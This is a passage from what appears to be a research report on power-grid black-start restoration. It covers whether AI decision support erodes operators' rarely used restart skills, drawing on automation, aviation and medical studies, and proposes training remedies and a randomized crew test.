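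The project tested a prototype of the controller on a simulated network, and engineers in Scotland energised sections of real network from local generators in live trials. The live trials are better evidence than a calculation on a nine-bus model because real transformers draw inrush current and real relays can trip. But in a trial, engineers have prepared, know which breakers are open, have working telephones, and can stop if something looks wrong.

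A controller of this kind would also take over one of the hardest parts of a restart, holding a small island's frequency steady as load is reconnected. That could make restoration more reliable but give operators less reason to practise the task by hand.

### When the grid doesn't match the model

Chowdhury and Li's system uses the same record of the network to list the permitted actions and to test them, so a false breaker reading can make a dangerous action look safe, as it can with eGridGPT's digital twin. Software could reduce this danger by testing each step against every combination of open and closed positions for the doubtful breakers. Ten doubtful breakers give 1,024 combinations, which a computer could check quickly with a simple power-flow calculation. The results would show which few breakers a crew should inspect before the next step. However, the operator would still have to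 identify which breaker readings might be false.

Equipment that fails partway through is another problem. Sun and colleagues, Virginillo and colleagues and Zou and colleagues all assume that whatever comes on stays on. Real restarts have been less orderly. Spanish operators, for example, lost the southern island 90 minutes after it began. The software can still help if someone enters the new state of the grid and the software recalculates in time. Sun and colleagues allow for stations that can't start by removing them from the problem and looking for a new plan. If no plan works, they remove more stations.

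Customer load is also uncertain. Virginillo et al. and Zou et al. give each block a fixed size, which ignores cold load pickup. According to Shi et al., simple models of this effect leave out uncertainty, and models that include it need more advanced methods. An operator can deal with some of this uncertainty by connecting half a block and watching the frequency before deciding on the rest. Software could follow the same rule, but a plan that treats load as fixed would not call for it.

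Poor communications can make a correct plan fail. The 94-minute plan in Zou and colleagues' simulation allows two minutes between actions, or 47 intervals. If remote control fails and crews have to work by phone, with each interval taking ten minutes, the same plan takes almost eight hours. A station with a hot boiler could then miss its latest start time, and the order of actions that was best for two-minute intervals might no longer be a good one.

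It is harder to judge how well these methods would work on a large grid. Planners can divide a large grid into sections and solve each separately, which makes the small test grids more relevant than they may seem. But a nine-bus grid is still very small, and Virginillo and colleagues note that earlier researchers had trouble extending an optimisation method to 118 buses. Operators also have to join the sections eventually, and the best plan for one section may delay power to its neighbour.

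These researchers mostly compared their programs with other programs or with rules of thumb. To find out whether the software would help in a control room, they would have to give experienced operators the same simulated blackouts with and without it, and record how often an island collapsed and how long the restart took. The exercises should include a false breaker reading, a station that trips after starting and a block of load twice the expected size. If the software gets perfect data, the exercise will mostly measure how fast it calculates, and computers already calculate much faster than people.

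## Does automation weaken skills that are rarely used?

People lose skills they don't use, and they seem to lose mental skills faster than physical ones. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments, with some from airline pilots and doctors. Nobody appears to have tested grid operators on the same simulated restart before and after software took over part of their daily work. Any estimate of how much restart skill they would lose to AI therefore has to be based on evidence from other occupations.

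### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that automation weakens rarely used skills is much older than AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, but her paper opens with a 1975 quotation describing electric power networks as highly automated systems that still need people.

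"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and want to replace them. The designers automate every task they know how to and leave the rest to the operator. In some plants, normal running and shutdown are automatic but people still handle start-up and emergencies. The operator's job becomes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

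Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched a machine for years may control the process like a beginner. When the readings look wrong, they can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or they have misjudged their own action. They also have to take over when something is already going wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

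Bainbridge argues that people best recall knowledge they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practical exercises gives them little they can use. She reports a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators would not have.

Operators also need time to understand what a process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine has no time to prepare and must act on very little information.

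Watching the machine is also hard, because even a highly motivated person can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice if the alarms fail. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

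She also expected computer advice to cause problems. People who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and doesn't measure how much skill operators lose. She also qualifies her argument by noting that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. Transmission operators still receive alarms all day, so they get this experience. Software that sorts the alarms would bring them closer to the operators she is concerned about, who get less of it.

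Some operators seem to have recognized the problem themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Four separate effects

People often use "deskilling" for several different problems. Operators can lose a skill or never learn it, but they can also lose track of the grid or accept bad advice while still being able to do the work.

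| Effect | Who is affected | What might happen in a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | People who once knew how to do the task | An operator forgets to raise the frequency before connecting load |
| Failure to learn | New staff | An operator has never had to work out why the voltage on a long, empty line is high |
| Loss of awareness | Anyone who watches software do the work | The software stops, and the operator doesn't know which lines are live |
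| Uncritical acceptance | Anyone who receives advice | An operator energises a line on the software's advice, despite a crew's warning about a breaker |

The right remedy depends on whether a company's operators have lost a skill, never learned it, or trust automation too much. Refresher training can restore a lost skill, but it may be far too short for someone who never had it. Neither refresher nor initial training will necessarily stop an expert from trusting a bad recommendation at the end of a 12-hour shift.

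### How fast do unused skills fade?

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined results from 53 articles in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. In most of the studies, researchers trained people in a task, tested them straight afterwards, and tested them again after a period without practice. Arthur and colleagues expressed the change as:

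d = (M_later − M_trained) / S

M_trained is the average score right after training, M_later is the average after the gap, and S is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If trainees average 80 points at first and 70.5 later, and S is 10, then d = −0.95. The average d across all the gaps was also −0.95, after the team removed outliers and made a small statistical correction.

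For gaps of more than a year, the average was about −1.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 90% of the group did straight after training. This doesn't mean the average person lost 90% of their skill. The −1.3 average comes from only three results, and the paper's abstract gives −1.4 instead.

The average loss was larger after gaps of one to seven days (about −1.0) than after gaps of one to three months (−0.65). Trainees presumably didn't regain skill during the longer gaps, so the likely reason is that the studies with longer gaps used different tasks.

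Cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, had an average loss of 1.15, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks. Accuracy declined by 1.00 and speed by 0.32. Much of an operator's work in a black start is cognitive. It also has to be accurate, because giving a crew the wrong breaker number is worse than taking another minute to check it.

People also did much worse when they were later tested in conditions that differed from their training, with an average loss of 2.07, compared with 0.94 in similar conditions. Only four results came from different conditions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. It is still a reason to worry about drills in which every screen works, because in a real blackout some screens probably won't.

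A larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without use, people lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. If restoration skills faded at the same rate, operators who trained once a year without practicing in between would lose more than half of their accuracy gains before the next session, and field crews may go two years or more between sessions.

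Other research suggests a smaller loss at work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from training relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of 0.38. After gaps of more than a day, losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 and had no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap.

These averages can't show how often operators need black-start drills. About 88% of the results Arthur and colleagues used came from laboratories. Many grid operators have worked with the equipment for years and use some of the same knowledge every day, so they should forget less than somebody who learned an unfamiliar task in an afternoon. Because their daily work slows the loss, it matters which tasks software takes over.

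### Airline pilots

Pilots are a closer comparison because they are experienced professionals who use automation every day and must be able to manage without it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, including more than 600 in the previous year.

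Casner and colleagues tested the hand flying of 16 pilots by giving them routes to follow with different amounts of help. Sometimes the autopilot flew, and sometimes the pilots flew by hand while a flight director showed them which control movements to make and an automatic throttle managed the engines. Sometimes they flew from the basic instruments without the autopilot or flight director. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way.

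The pilots' hand flying was mostly sound. On the arrival, they missed 8% of speed targets with the autopilot, 23% with the flight director and automatic throttle, and 15% on basic instruments, but these differences were not statistically significant. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets with the flight director and automatic throttle, and only 2 of 32 on basic instruments. They did worse with partial automation perhaps because they didn't fully understand how the automatic throttle behaved without the autopilot. Operators in a blackout may face a similar problem when some displays work and others are dead or wrong.

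The pilots had more serious trouble with the thinking that flying requires than with flying by hand. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacon, which none of them still practised, instead of by flight computer. The researchers also secretly turned off the warnings and gave the pilots faulty instruments. Most pilots could tune a beacon and fly to it, but while navigating this way they missed 5 of 32 altitude targets by an average of 4,686 feet. In the hand-flying test, the average miss on arrival was under 1,000 feet. Errors of over 4,000 feet look more like a forgotten step than clumsy flying.

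About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying and about 7% of the time when they flew on basic instruments. Pilots' performance on the cognitive tasks was associated with how much their minds wandered while they used automation. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may retain their cognitive skills better if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation.

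The study doesn't show that automation caused the problems, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had flown without automation. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), a Flight Safety Foundation article, reported that extensive use of automation "causes pilots to lose proficiency", a stronger claim than the study's design can support. The pattern does agree with a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight declined significantly.

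Aviation regulators act on this difference. According to Casner and colleagues, US pilots may still fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but they lose the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thinking, after only six months. NERC's one-off competence check does not distinguish between kinds of task.

### Doctors who had used AI

The best-known evidence on AI itself comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, August 2025). At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors there then did some colonoscopies with the software and some without, depending on the date.

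Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

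If AI caused the fall, experts can start to do worse without it after only three months. But the study was observational and included no centres that never received the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed to the workload, which rose from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may miss more.

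The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less careful that AI couldn't make up for it, but it seems at least as likely that the patients or the working conditions were different.

The fall might also have more to do with attention than with skill. A doctor used to an on-screen marker may search less carefully without it, but recover quickly once they notice the habit. The study can't distinguish this habit from a lasting loss of ability, which would worry grid companies much more.

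All 16 pilots said they had practised flying on basic instruments extensively in their early training, and the doctors had learned to find growths without AI. These studies therefore provide almost no evidence about people who learn a job with the software already in place. Any loss of skill from learning this way would also be slow to appear. If careers last 30 years and retirements are evenly spread, it takes 15 years for half of a control room's staff to have started after the software arrived. Meanwhile, the company could pass every drill because its older operators know what to do.

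### What researchers know about grid operators

Research on grid operators mostly reports their expectations. *Navigating the Future Control Room* (Svensson, Osvalder and Borell, 2024) reports interviews with 16 specialists in the Nordic countries. Eleven thought more automation could turn operators into observers, and six worried about keeping skills and knowledge. Several said the system will sometimes fail and people will have to return to manual tasks.

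These numbers are weak evidence about grid operators, because 11 of the 16 participants worked in nuclear power and only three in transmission. Svensson and colleagues also found participants through existing contacts and their recommendations, so the group may not be typical. The details of the interviews are more useful. People in transmission said that operators often analyse incoming data separately and hold a short meeting when they disagree. Working through these disagreements is good practice for the first hours of a blackout, when operators have to decide together which readings to believe. Some interviewees hoped that decision-support software would remove the risk of conflicting views, but software that gives everyone the same answer would also give operators less of this practice.

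People who worked in nuclear power raised concerns about new staff. Most nuclear operators start as technicians in the plant and move up to the control room. Five interviewees discussed how automation could change what and how operators learn. If operators have to watch several processes, they might come to know the computer system better than the plant itself.

Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, added a questionnaire and focused on transmission. She reports that operators' work has shifted from monitoring towards action because the grid is more volatile, but that they expect automation to make it more passive again. The grid is so complex that more automation would fit operators' needs, but past experience with new tools has left them with doubts about whether the next ones will work. Svensson recommends recurrent training so that operators can handle system failures and still work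 manually.

She also describes a daily practice that is disappearing. Nordic grid companies correct imbalances partly by calling on reserve power. Operators have mostly done this by telephone, but the companies are automating it. The change makes sense when conditions can shift within minutes, but operators will have fewer reasons to phone the people they would need to reach in a blackout, and less practice in giving clear instructions by voice.

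NERC has also warned about habit and about operators being "out of the loop", meaning they no longer follow what the automatic system is doing. These warnings show that the industry takes the problem seriously, but they don't measure it.

Experiments with operators who receive AI advice are at an early stage. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tried out a neural network that recommends what to do when a line or generator might fail. They designed measures of how long operators take, how much they change on the grid, and how far equipment remains outside its limits. They also tracked workload through questionnaires and heartbeat variation, and asked about trust.

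The study had only one pilot participant, so it mainly demonstrates the method. Researchers could use the same method to measure whether operators accept recommendations uncritically if they recruited enough operators and included some wrong recommendations. To find out whether operators lose skill, researchers would have to test the same people without the software months or years later.

Operators can also trust software too little. Wenskovitch and colleagues distinguish relying on automation inappropriately from rejecting useful help. Bainbridge cites work from 1972 in which people let a computer make most of the decisions when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. If grid operators behave the same way, they may accept the software's advice on quiet days, when they could be practising, and then ignore it in a blackout, relying instead on judgment they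 have rarely used.

### Can operators lose a skill they never use?

A restart is an odd case because most operators will never do one. Suppose a total blackout happens once in 50 years on average, and one of five crews is on shift when it does. In any year, an operator then has a 1 in 250 chance of handling it. Over a 30-year career, the chance of handling at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/250)^30 ≈ 0.11

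An operator's chance of handling a grid restart during their career is about 11%, and the chance of handling two is less than 1%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rate. If each restart lasted long enough for a second crew to take over, as a 15-hour restart like Spain's probably would, each operator's chance would rise to about 21%, so most would still retire without ever having restarted a grid.

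The armed forces also have to maintain skills that are rarely used. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, observes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. Those skills have to come from training. Grid operators already learn to build a cranking path or join two islands almost entirely in drills, so they have little real practice to lose when AI enters daily dispatch.

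AI threatens black start skills mainly by taking over the routine work that teaches operators how the grid behaves. Operators who sort alarms by hand learn which substations send false readings. Those who switch reactors every day learn how much each one moves the voltage, and those who phone power stations learn whom to ask at each. A drill may not teach any of this, because the instructor has to invent the faults and usually plays the people on the phone.

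Daily work prepares operators for some parts of a restart better than others. Years of routine dispatch on a large grid teach operators little about how large a block of load a single generator can accept. They learn that in a simulator, with or without AI. Daily work probably teaches them much more about voltage, doubtful readings and their colleagues. A company that automates these parts of the job therefore takes a greater risk with its operators' restart skills than one that only buys a better demand forecast.

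Loss of awareness probably matters less in a restart than in the minutes before a collapse, because a blackout changes so much that even an attentive operator has to establish the state of the grid again. Someone who had followed the grid closely would still have an advantage, such as remembering which line was out for maintenance. Losing awareness would be more dangerous if software ran the restart and failed halfway through, because the operator would have to take over several fragile islands they had not built.

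Grid operation also differs from the other trades in ways that could make skill loss less dangerous. A pilot may have only seconds to respond, and a doctor examines the patient more or less alone. Operators restarting a grid work for hours, with a written plan and colleagues who can catch a mistake. A half-forgotten procedure is less dangerous if somebody has time to look it up, provided the plan covers the problem and its readers understand the reason for each step.

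### Why the loss might be small

Operators can still restart grids despite automation. Spanish operators worked without their usual automatic frequency control for most of the 2025 restart, so drills and written plans probably preserve a good deal of skill.

Spain's grid restoration is weak evidence about AI's effect on these skills, because Spain had help from neighbouring grids and because newer AI assistants are meant to help with judgment, which older automation mostly left to people.

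AI could also give operators more time to think or train. Bainbridge describes a 1981 study in which pilots planned more deeply during an aircraft emergency when they had an autopilot, probably because they no longer had to control the aircraft from moment to moment. In the same study, pilots planned less with the autopilot in abnormal weather, presumably because it was handling the conditions. Automation can therefore free people to think about other things, but it can also lead them to stop thinking about the task it helps with.

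If software saved a quarter of the 40 staff hours that CAISO spends reviewing each day of planned outages, it would free 10 hours a day, or 3,650 a year, enough to give 100 people an extra 36 hours of training each. CAISO hasn't reported such a saving, and whether it would improve restart skills depends on how managers used the time, since they could just as easily reduce staff or take on more work.

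Inexperienced staff may gain the most from an assistant like EPRI's. A new operator could ask it why a voltage alarm appeared without interrupting a busy colleague, which could speed up learning, especially where experienced people are retiring. But Bainbridge also pointed out that people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means, so a display that makes everything clear at once may teach them less. A new operator could do very well with the assistant and still be unable to explain the same alarm without it, and their supervisor would have no reason to notice while the software was running.

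## How could restoration skill be kept alongside AI?

Grid companies could keep enough staff who can restart the grid unaided. They could instead require only that staff can judge and correct a restart plan made by software. Or they could automate the restart and rely on backup systems if something fails. Each option requires different training and is likely to fail in different ways.

### People who can restart the grid unaided

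The best argument for keeping crews who can restore the grid without software is that software helps least in the first hours of a blackout, when many readings are missing or wrong. A crew with a paper plan and working phones can still start, but the company has to train that crew before a blackout happens.

In December 2025, US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners released *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (NSA, 2025). The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It asks companies to ensure that AI-enabled processes can revert to manual control or traditional automation. A company could therefore follow this advice by keeping an older program as its fallback, without keeping a crew that could do the work manually.

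*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader case about dependence on AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need human labour and thought. If AI replaces that work, people could lose influence over all three, even if each AI system does what its owner asked. The paper doesn't discuss electricity grids or restoration, and mentions energy and infrastructure only in general terms.

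Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect a machine to take it over. The resulting skill shortage then makes the machine more necessary. This part of their argument applies well to grid companies. A company that expects good restoration software in five years might cut its simulator budget now, and a young engineer might choose another specialty. Restart skill could then decline before control rooms use any AI.

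Other parts of Kulveit and colleagues' argument apply less well to grid restoration. They expect competition to punish companies that keep strict human oversight, but a transmission company usually has no rival in its area. If operators forgot how to synchronise islands, that would also be a serious engineering problem, but not a step towards humans losing control over society.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Restart skill is in danger with or without such progress, and cutting training would probably do the most harm if progress stalled and the expected software never arrived.

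### People who can correct a machine's plan

Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, make a good case for sharing the work between operators and software. They expect the grid to become less predictable and to run closer to its limits, until operators can't rely mostly on their own knowledge and awareness. But they don't want operators only to check recommendations, because people in that role may give too much weight to the first information they receive, accept a single recommendation without thinking, and lose skills. They instead propose "hybrid intelligence", in which operators and software exchange information and learn from each other.

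The Dutch-German grid company TenneT already uses a tool, GridOptions, that could help operators keep some of their skill. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes the tool, which recommends ways to prevent overloads during the next 24 hours. PJM's rerouting software does a similar job, but Koster and colleagues call GridOptions one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room. It shows operators evidence for and against several options, which they can then weigh.

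GridOptions currently advises operators but can't take their input. Koster and colleagues want operators to be able to steer its search. After an unplanned outage, for example, an operator could tell the software to search only one region and finish within five minutes, then choose among the results. The design draws on two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud as they worked. Koster and colleagues haven't measured whether it preserves skill, and they designed it for a live grid rather than a black start.

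It is unclear how well someone could judge a restart plan without being able to make one. A second program could check whether reconnecting a block of load would pull the frequency too low. The operator is more useful for checking what the model can't, such as whether a breaker is really open or a crew can reach it. But someone who has never built a cranking path may not know what to check, so training people only to correct plans may save less than it seems to.

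### Automating the restart

Most operators will never restart a grid for real, which gives software a considerable advantage. It doesn't lose the skill between blackouts, and engineers can test it on thousands of simulated ones, while an operator may get only a drill or two a year. Kulveit and colleagues note that human expertise takes years to develop and can't be copied, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing.

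A backup system helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the main one. Suppose each of two systems fails by itself in 5% of blackouts. If those failures are independent, both fail in only 0.25% of blackouts. But if a cyberattack or an error in a shared grid model disables both in another 2%, they fail together in about 2.2%, nine times as often. A third system with the same weakness would barely reduce that figure. If a crew could restart the grid without these systems in 70% of the blackouts where both fail, only about 0.7% of all blackouts would be left with no way to restart.

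CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for that equipment. Their warning about language models doesn't rule out a conventional controller like the one in Britain's Distributed ReStart project.

Companies can choose between automation and people separately for each stage of a restart. An automatic controller is well suited to holding a small island's frequency steady because it can react faster than a person. People are better placed to decide which readings to believe and which power source to start from. Companies should keep enough crews who can work unaided to cover at least the first hours, and train them to take over an island if its controller fails.

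### Simulator sessions with surprise failures

Surprises in training seem to help people handle surprises later. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained 20 pilots in a flight simulator to deal with control problems. Half practised the problems in a predictable way, while the other half met them unpredictably and in varied forms. The second group coped better with a later surprise. This was a small study of a task that takes minutes, so it is only modest evidence about a grid restart that takes hours.

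Adding a failed generator or a false breaker reading to an existing simulator session requires little beyond the instructor's preparation. The main weakness is that operators know they are in a drill and expect something to go wrong. On an ordinary shift, they may take longer to doubt a reading.

Instructors also need a way to tell whether the sessions work. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes how the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) measured situation awareness, meaning how well operators understand what is happening on the grid. While operators from four power companies trained on a simulator, the trainer periodically asked them what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, then rated their answers from 1 (incomplete awareness) to 5 (complete awareness).

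PNNL's researchers also analysed the discussions and found that awareness alone didn't capture how operators thought. Operators moved quickly from what they saw to what they would do, and considered what might upset the plan. One said they could restore supply alone, but more quickly with a line from the neighbouring Bonneville system. An operator could score well on awareness and still choose a poor plan. The ratings came from the trainer, who may have found it hard to be impartial, and they didn't measure AI's effect on awareness.

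Fallon describes a newer 12-hour course in critical thinking. It begins with an exercise without guidance and ends with a case study for several operators. PNNL plans to record which displays operators open after a fault, and in what order, then compare this with an ideal sequence:

content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

order accuracy = L / K

TP and K both stand for the number of steps the operator shares with the ideal sequence. FP is the number of extra steps, and FN is the number missed. L is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both sequences, ignoring any steps in between. Suppose the ideal sequence is alarms, grid diagram, generator output, voltages and reserves, and an operator opens alarms, generator output, grid diagram and weather. Content accuracy is then 3/(3 + 1 + 2), or 0.5, and order accuracy is 2/3.

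These scores would show an instructor where someone skipped a check. But they depend on the assumption that one sequence is best, and a good operator might have a reason to look at the weather first.

### Drills without AI or SCADA

A few companies in FERC's study found problems by drilling without SCADA or the EMS. This is evidence that such drills expose gaps, but it doesn't show that they preserve skill.

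Drills that simulate a full loss of SCADA need more people than an ordinary simulator session, because someone has to act as substation staff and phone in readings. Turning off the AI assistant takes almost no effort, so a company could do that in every restoration drill and simulate the full loss of SCADA in one drill a year.

Drills that switch everything off may also be too simple, since the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. Some drills should therefore leave the assistant running on bad data, and others should remove it after it has helped build two or three islands, so that operators have to work out what it did before they can continue.

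### Shifts without recommendations

Regular shifts without AI recommendations would give operators practice on a live grid, with real faults and real people on the phone. If a company hid the recommendations on one shift in ten, an operator who works 150 shifts a year would get 15 such shifts. They might also reduce mind-wandering, which Casner and colleagues linked to worse performance in pilots, but that link doesn't show that the shifts would preserve skill.

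The company would give up the software's help on those shifts, which might mean more expensive generation or a missed warning. It could reduce the risk by running the software in the background and having it alert a supervisor to anything dangerous. But managers would have a reason to cancel unaided shifts in busy weeks, when operators would learn the most. Kulveit and colleagues predict a similar problem for limits on AI in general, since people have more incentive to evade a limit when following it means giving up more value.

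Unaided shifts also can't replace restart drills, since normal operation never includes energising a dead line from a single generator.

### Committing to a plan before seeing the machine's

A control room could keep the software's recommendation hidden until the operator has entered their own. This would address the anchoring that Marot and colleagues worry about. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including having them decide first. In an experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The experiment measured reliance on bad advice, not whether people kept a skill for a year.

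This practice needn't take much time. If the software needs five minutes to search for options, the operator can sketch a plan while it runs. In a real emergency, the company should show the operator the software's recommendation as soon as it is ready.

Operators might type in anything to make the recommendation appear. Supervisors could discourage this by going over a few disagreements with the operators each week to work out whether the entry or the recommendation was right. These reviews would also give operators the feedback they need to improve.

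### Joint exercises

Roggatz, Kreienkamp and Koppelkamm (2026) describe a European programme that trains staff from different control centres together. Each control centre's team sits in its own row at a simulator and phones the others, as it would on a real shift. The programme has several levels:

| Course | Who trains together | Typical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Company | One or two teams from the same company, ideally with blackstart station staff | Black start, or restoration from a neighbour |
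| Inter-company | A grid company with its distributors and power station operators | Joint restoration, power shortage, voltage collapse |
| Between grid companies | Neighbouring transmission companies | A split system, islands to rejoin, manual frequency control |

The courses between grid companies last three days, and in central and eastern Europe eight companies take part, with up to 35 operators training at once. Trainers can stop the simulation to discuss a misunderstanding. The black-start courses let station staff and grid operators check whether their procedures fit together, which would be much harder to do from two separate documents.

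The simulator doesn't copy each company's own software, so operators have to learn how to use it first. This could help them keep their restart skills, because a team would probably have to work without its usual AI assistant.

Roggatz and colleagues say the courses have been proven to improve operators' performance, but they work for DUtrain, the company that runs the training centre, and their reference for this claim is its website. They report no scores from before and after a course. They also don't list substation crews among the participants, although a restart may depend on those crews if remote control fails. A course for 35 people takes up 105 working days of staff time, not counting travel. Including crews would add to that, but a company could at least station a few of them at a real substation to take switching instructions by phone while the operators use the simulator.

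### AI-generated scenarios and coaching

AI could also improve training. Marot and colleagues criticise today's simulators for starting from a single standard situation and offering only low-level actions. They want software to replay difficult real cases, compare operators' performance and recommend exercises for each person's weaknesses. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, an EU project called AI4REALNET has built programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test AI tools. Trainers could perhaps use similar programs to test operators.

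*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) suggests that an AI assistant could help trainees explore how the grid behaves without first mastering every simulation program, and could guide them when experienced operators are too busy. This is a proposal, not evidence that trainees learn more.

Once a company has the software, each extra scenario should cost little, though an instructor still has to check that it is realistic. An AI coach may also explain too much. Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler, applied psychologists in Switzerland, say people need to experiment and reflect to learn. A coach should therefore let a trainee lose a simulated island and try to explain the failure before the coach gives the answer.

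### Finding the staff

All these remedies need operators who can be spared from their desks. Kelly (2024), in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, a report by EPRI for the Australian science agency CSIRO, says grid companies are losing experienced operators and struggling to replace them and to train and retain new ones. Kelly expects the number of operators to stay roughly constant while the amount of data grows, but gives no figures for retirements or how long a new operator takes to qualify.

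Eight weeks of training a year would add roughly one operator per desk. Each desk must be staffed for 8,760 hours a year, so if an operator works 1,800 hours, the company needs about 4.9 operators per desk. If eight 40-hour weeks of that time go to training, as PJM's eight weeks a year might imply, it needs about 5.9. For five desks, that means about 30 people instead of 24 or 25.

Suppose three of those 30 leave each year and each replacement takes two years to qualify. Six people are then still learning at any time, which leaves 24 who can work alone, about enough to cover the desks if none of them takes time away to train. These figures are illustrative, but a control room in this position can appear fully staffed and still have nobody to spare for a drill.

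Roggatz and colleagues observe that not every operator can work at every desk, so a spare operator may not be able to cover for one who needs training. Picault and Goubet note that experienced operators have limited time to mentor newcomers. Any staff time that AI saves could help with both cover and mentoring.

### A test of whether AI weakens restart skill

This report proposes the following test. Before a company introduces an AI assistant, each crew restores the same simulated grid without it. The company then gives the assistant to half the crews, chosen at random, for their daily work. All crews get the same drills over the next year, then restore the simulated grid again without the assistant.

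The simulation should run for six hours and include surprises such as a false breaker reading. Researchers would need two versions of equal difficulty so that crews could not rely on remembering where the faults were. In each group, half the crews would start with one version and half with the other. Scorers should not know which crews had used AI.

| Measure | How to score it | What could mislead |
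|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes until half the load is back | A fast crew may have taken risks |
| Load recovered | Energy supplied to customers within six hours | A crew may neglect a nuclear station to gain load |
| Limit violations | How far and how long voltage and frequency leave their limits | Many small violations may matter less than a large one |
| Islands lost | Number of collapses and load lost in each | Collapses may be too rare for a clear comparison |

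Researchers should report the four measures separately, since any combined score would depend on how much they thought a lost island was worth. For each measure, the effect of AI would be:

D = (A_later − A_before) − (C_later − C_before)

A is the average for crews with AI, and C is the average for crews without it. If the crews with AI slow from 300 to 340 minutes and the others slow from 300 to 310, D is 40 − 10 = 30 minutes.

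A reliable answer would take many crews. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 15.7 × (s / D)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the crews' changes in time. If s is 40 minutes, detecting a 30-minute loss needs 28 crews in each group, while detecting a 60-minute loss needs seven or eight. With four people per crew, the larger test would need 224 operators and 448 working days over the two rounds, about as many as four of the three-day European courses. Several companies would have to take part, and they could use courses their staff already attend.

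Industrial researchers have already compared separate groups of people. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment with 92 volunteers in a simulated chemical-plant control room, split into four equal groups with different levels of support, up to an AI system. It was designed to measure how much the support helped, not what people could do after losing it.

A second unaided run the next day would double the number of working days, but it would help companies choose a remedy. If the AI crews did badly on the first day but caught up on the second, a short refresher might be enough. If they stayed behind, they would need longer training or more unaided work.

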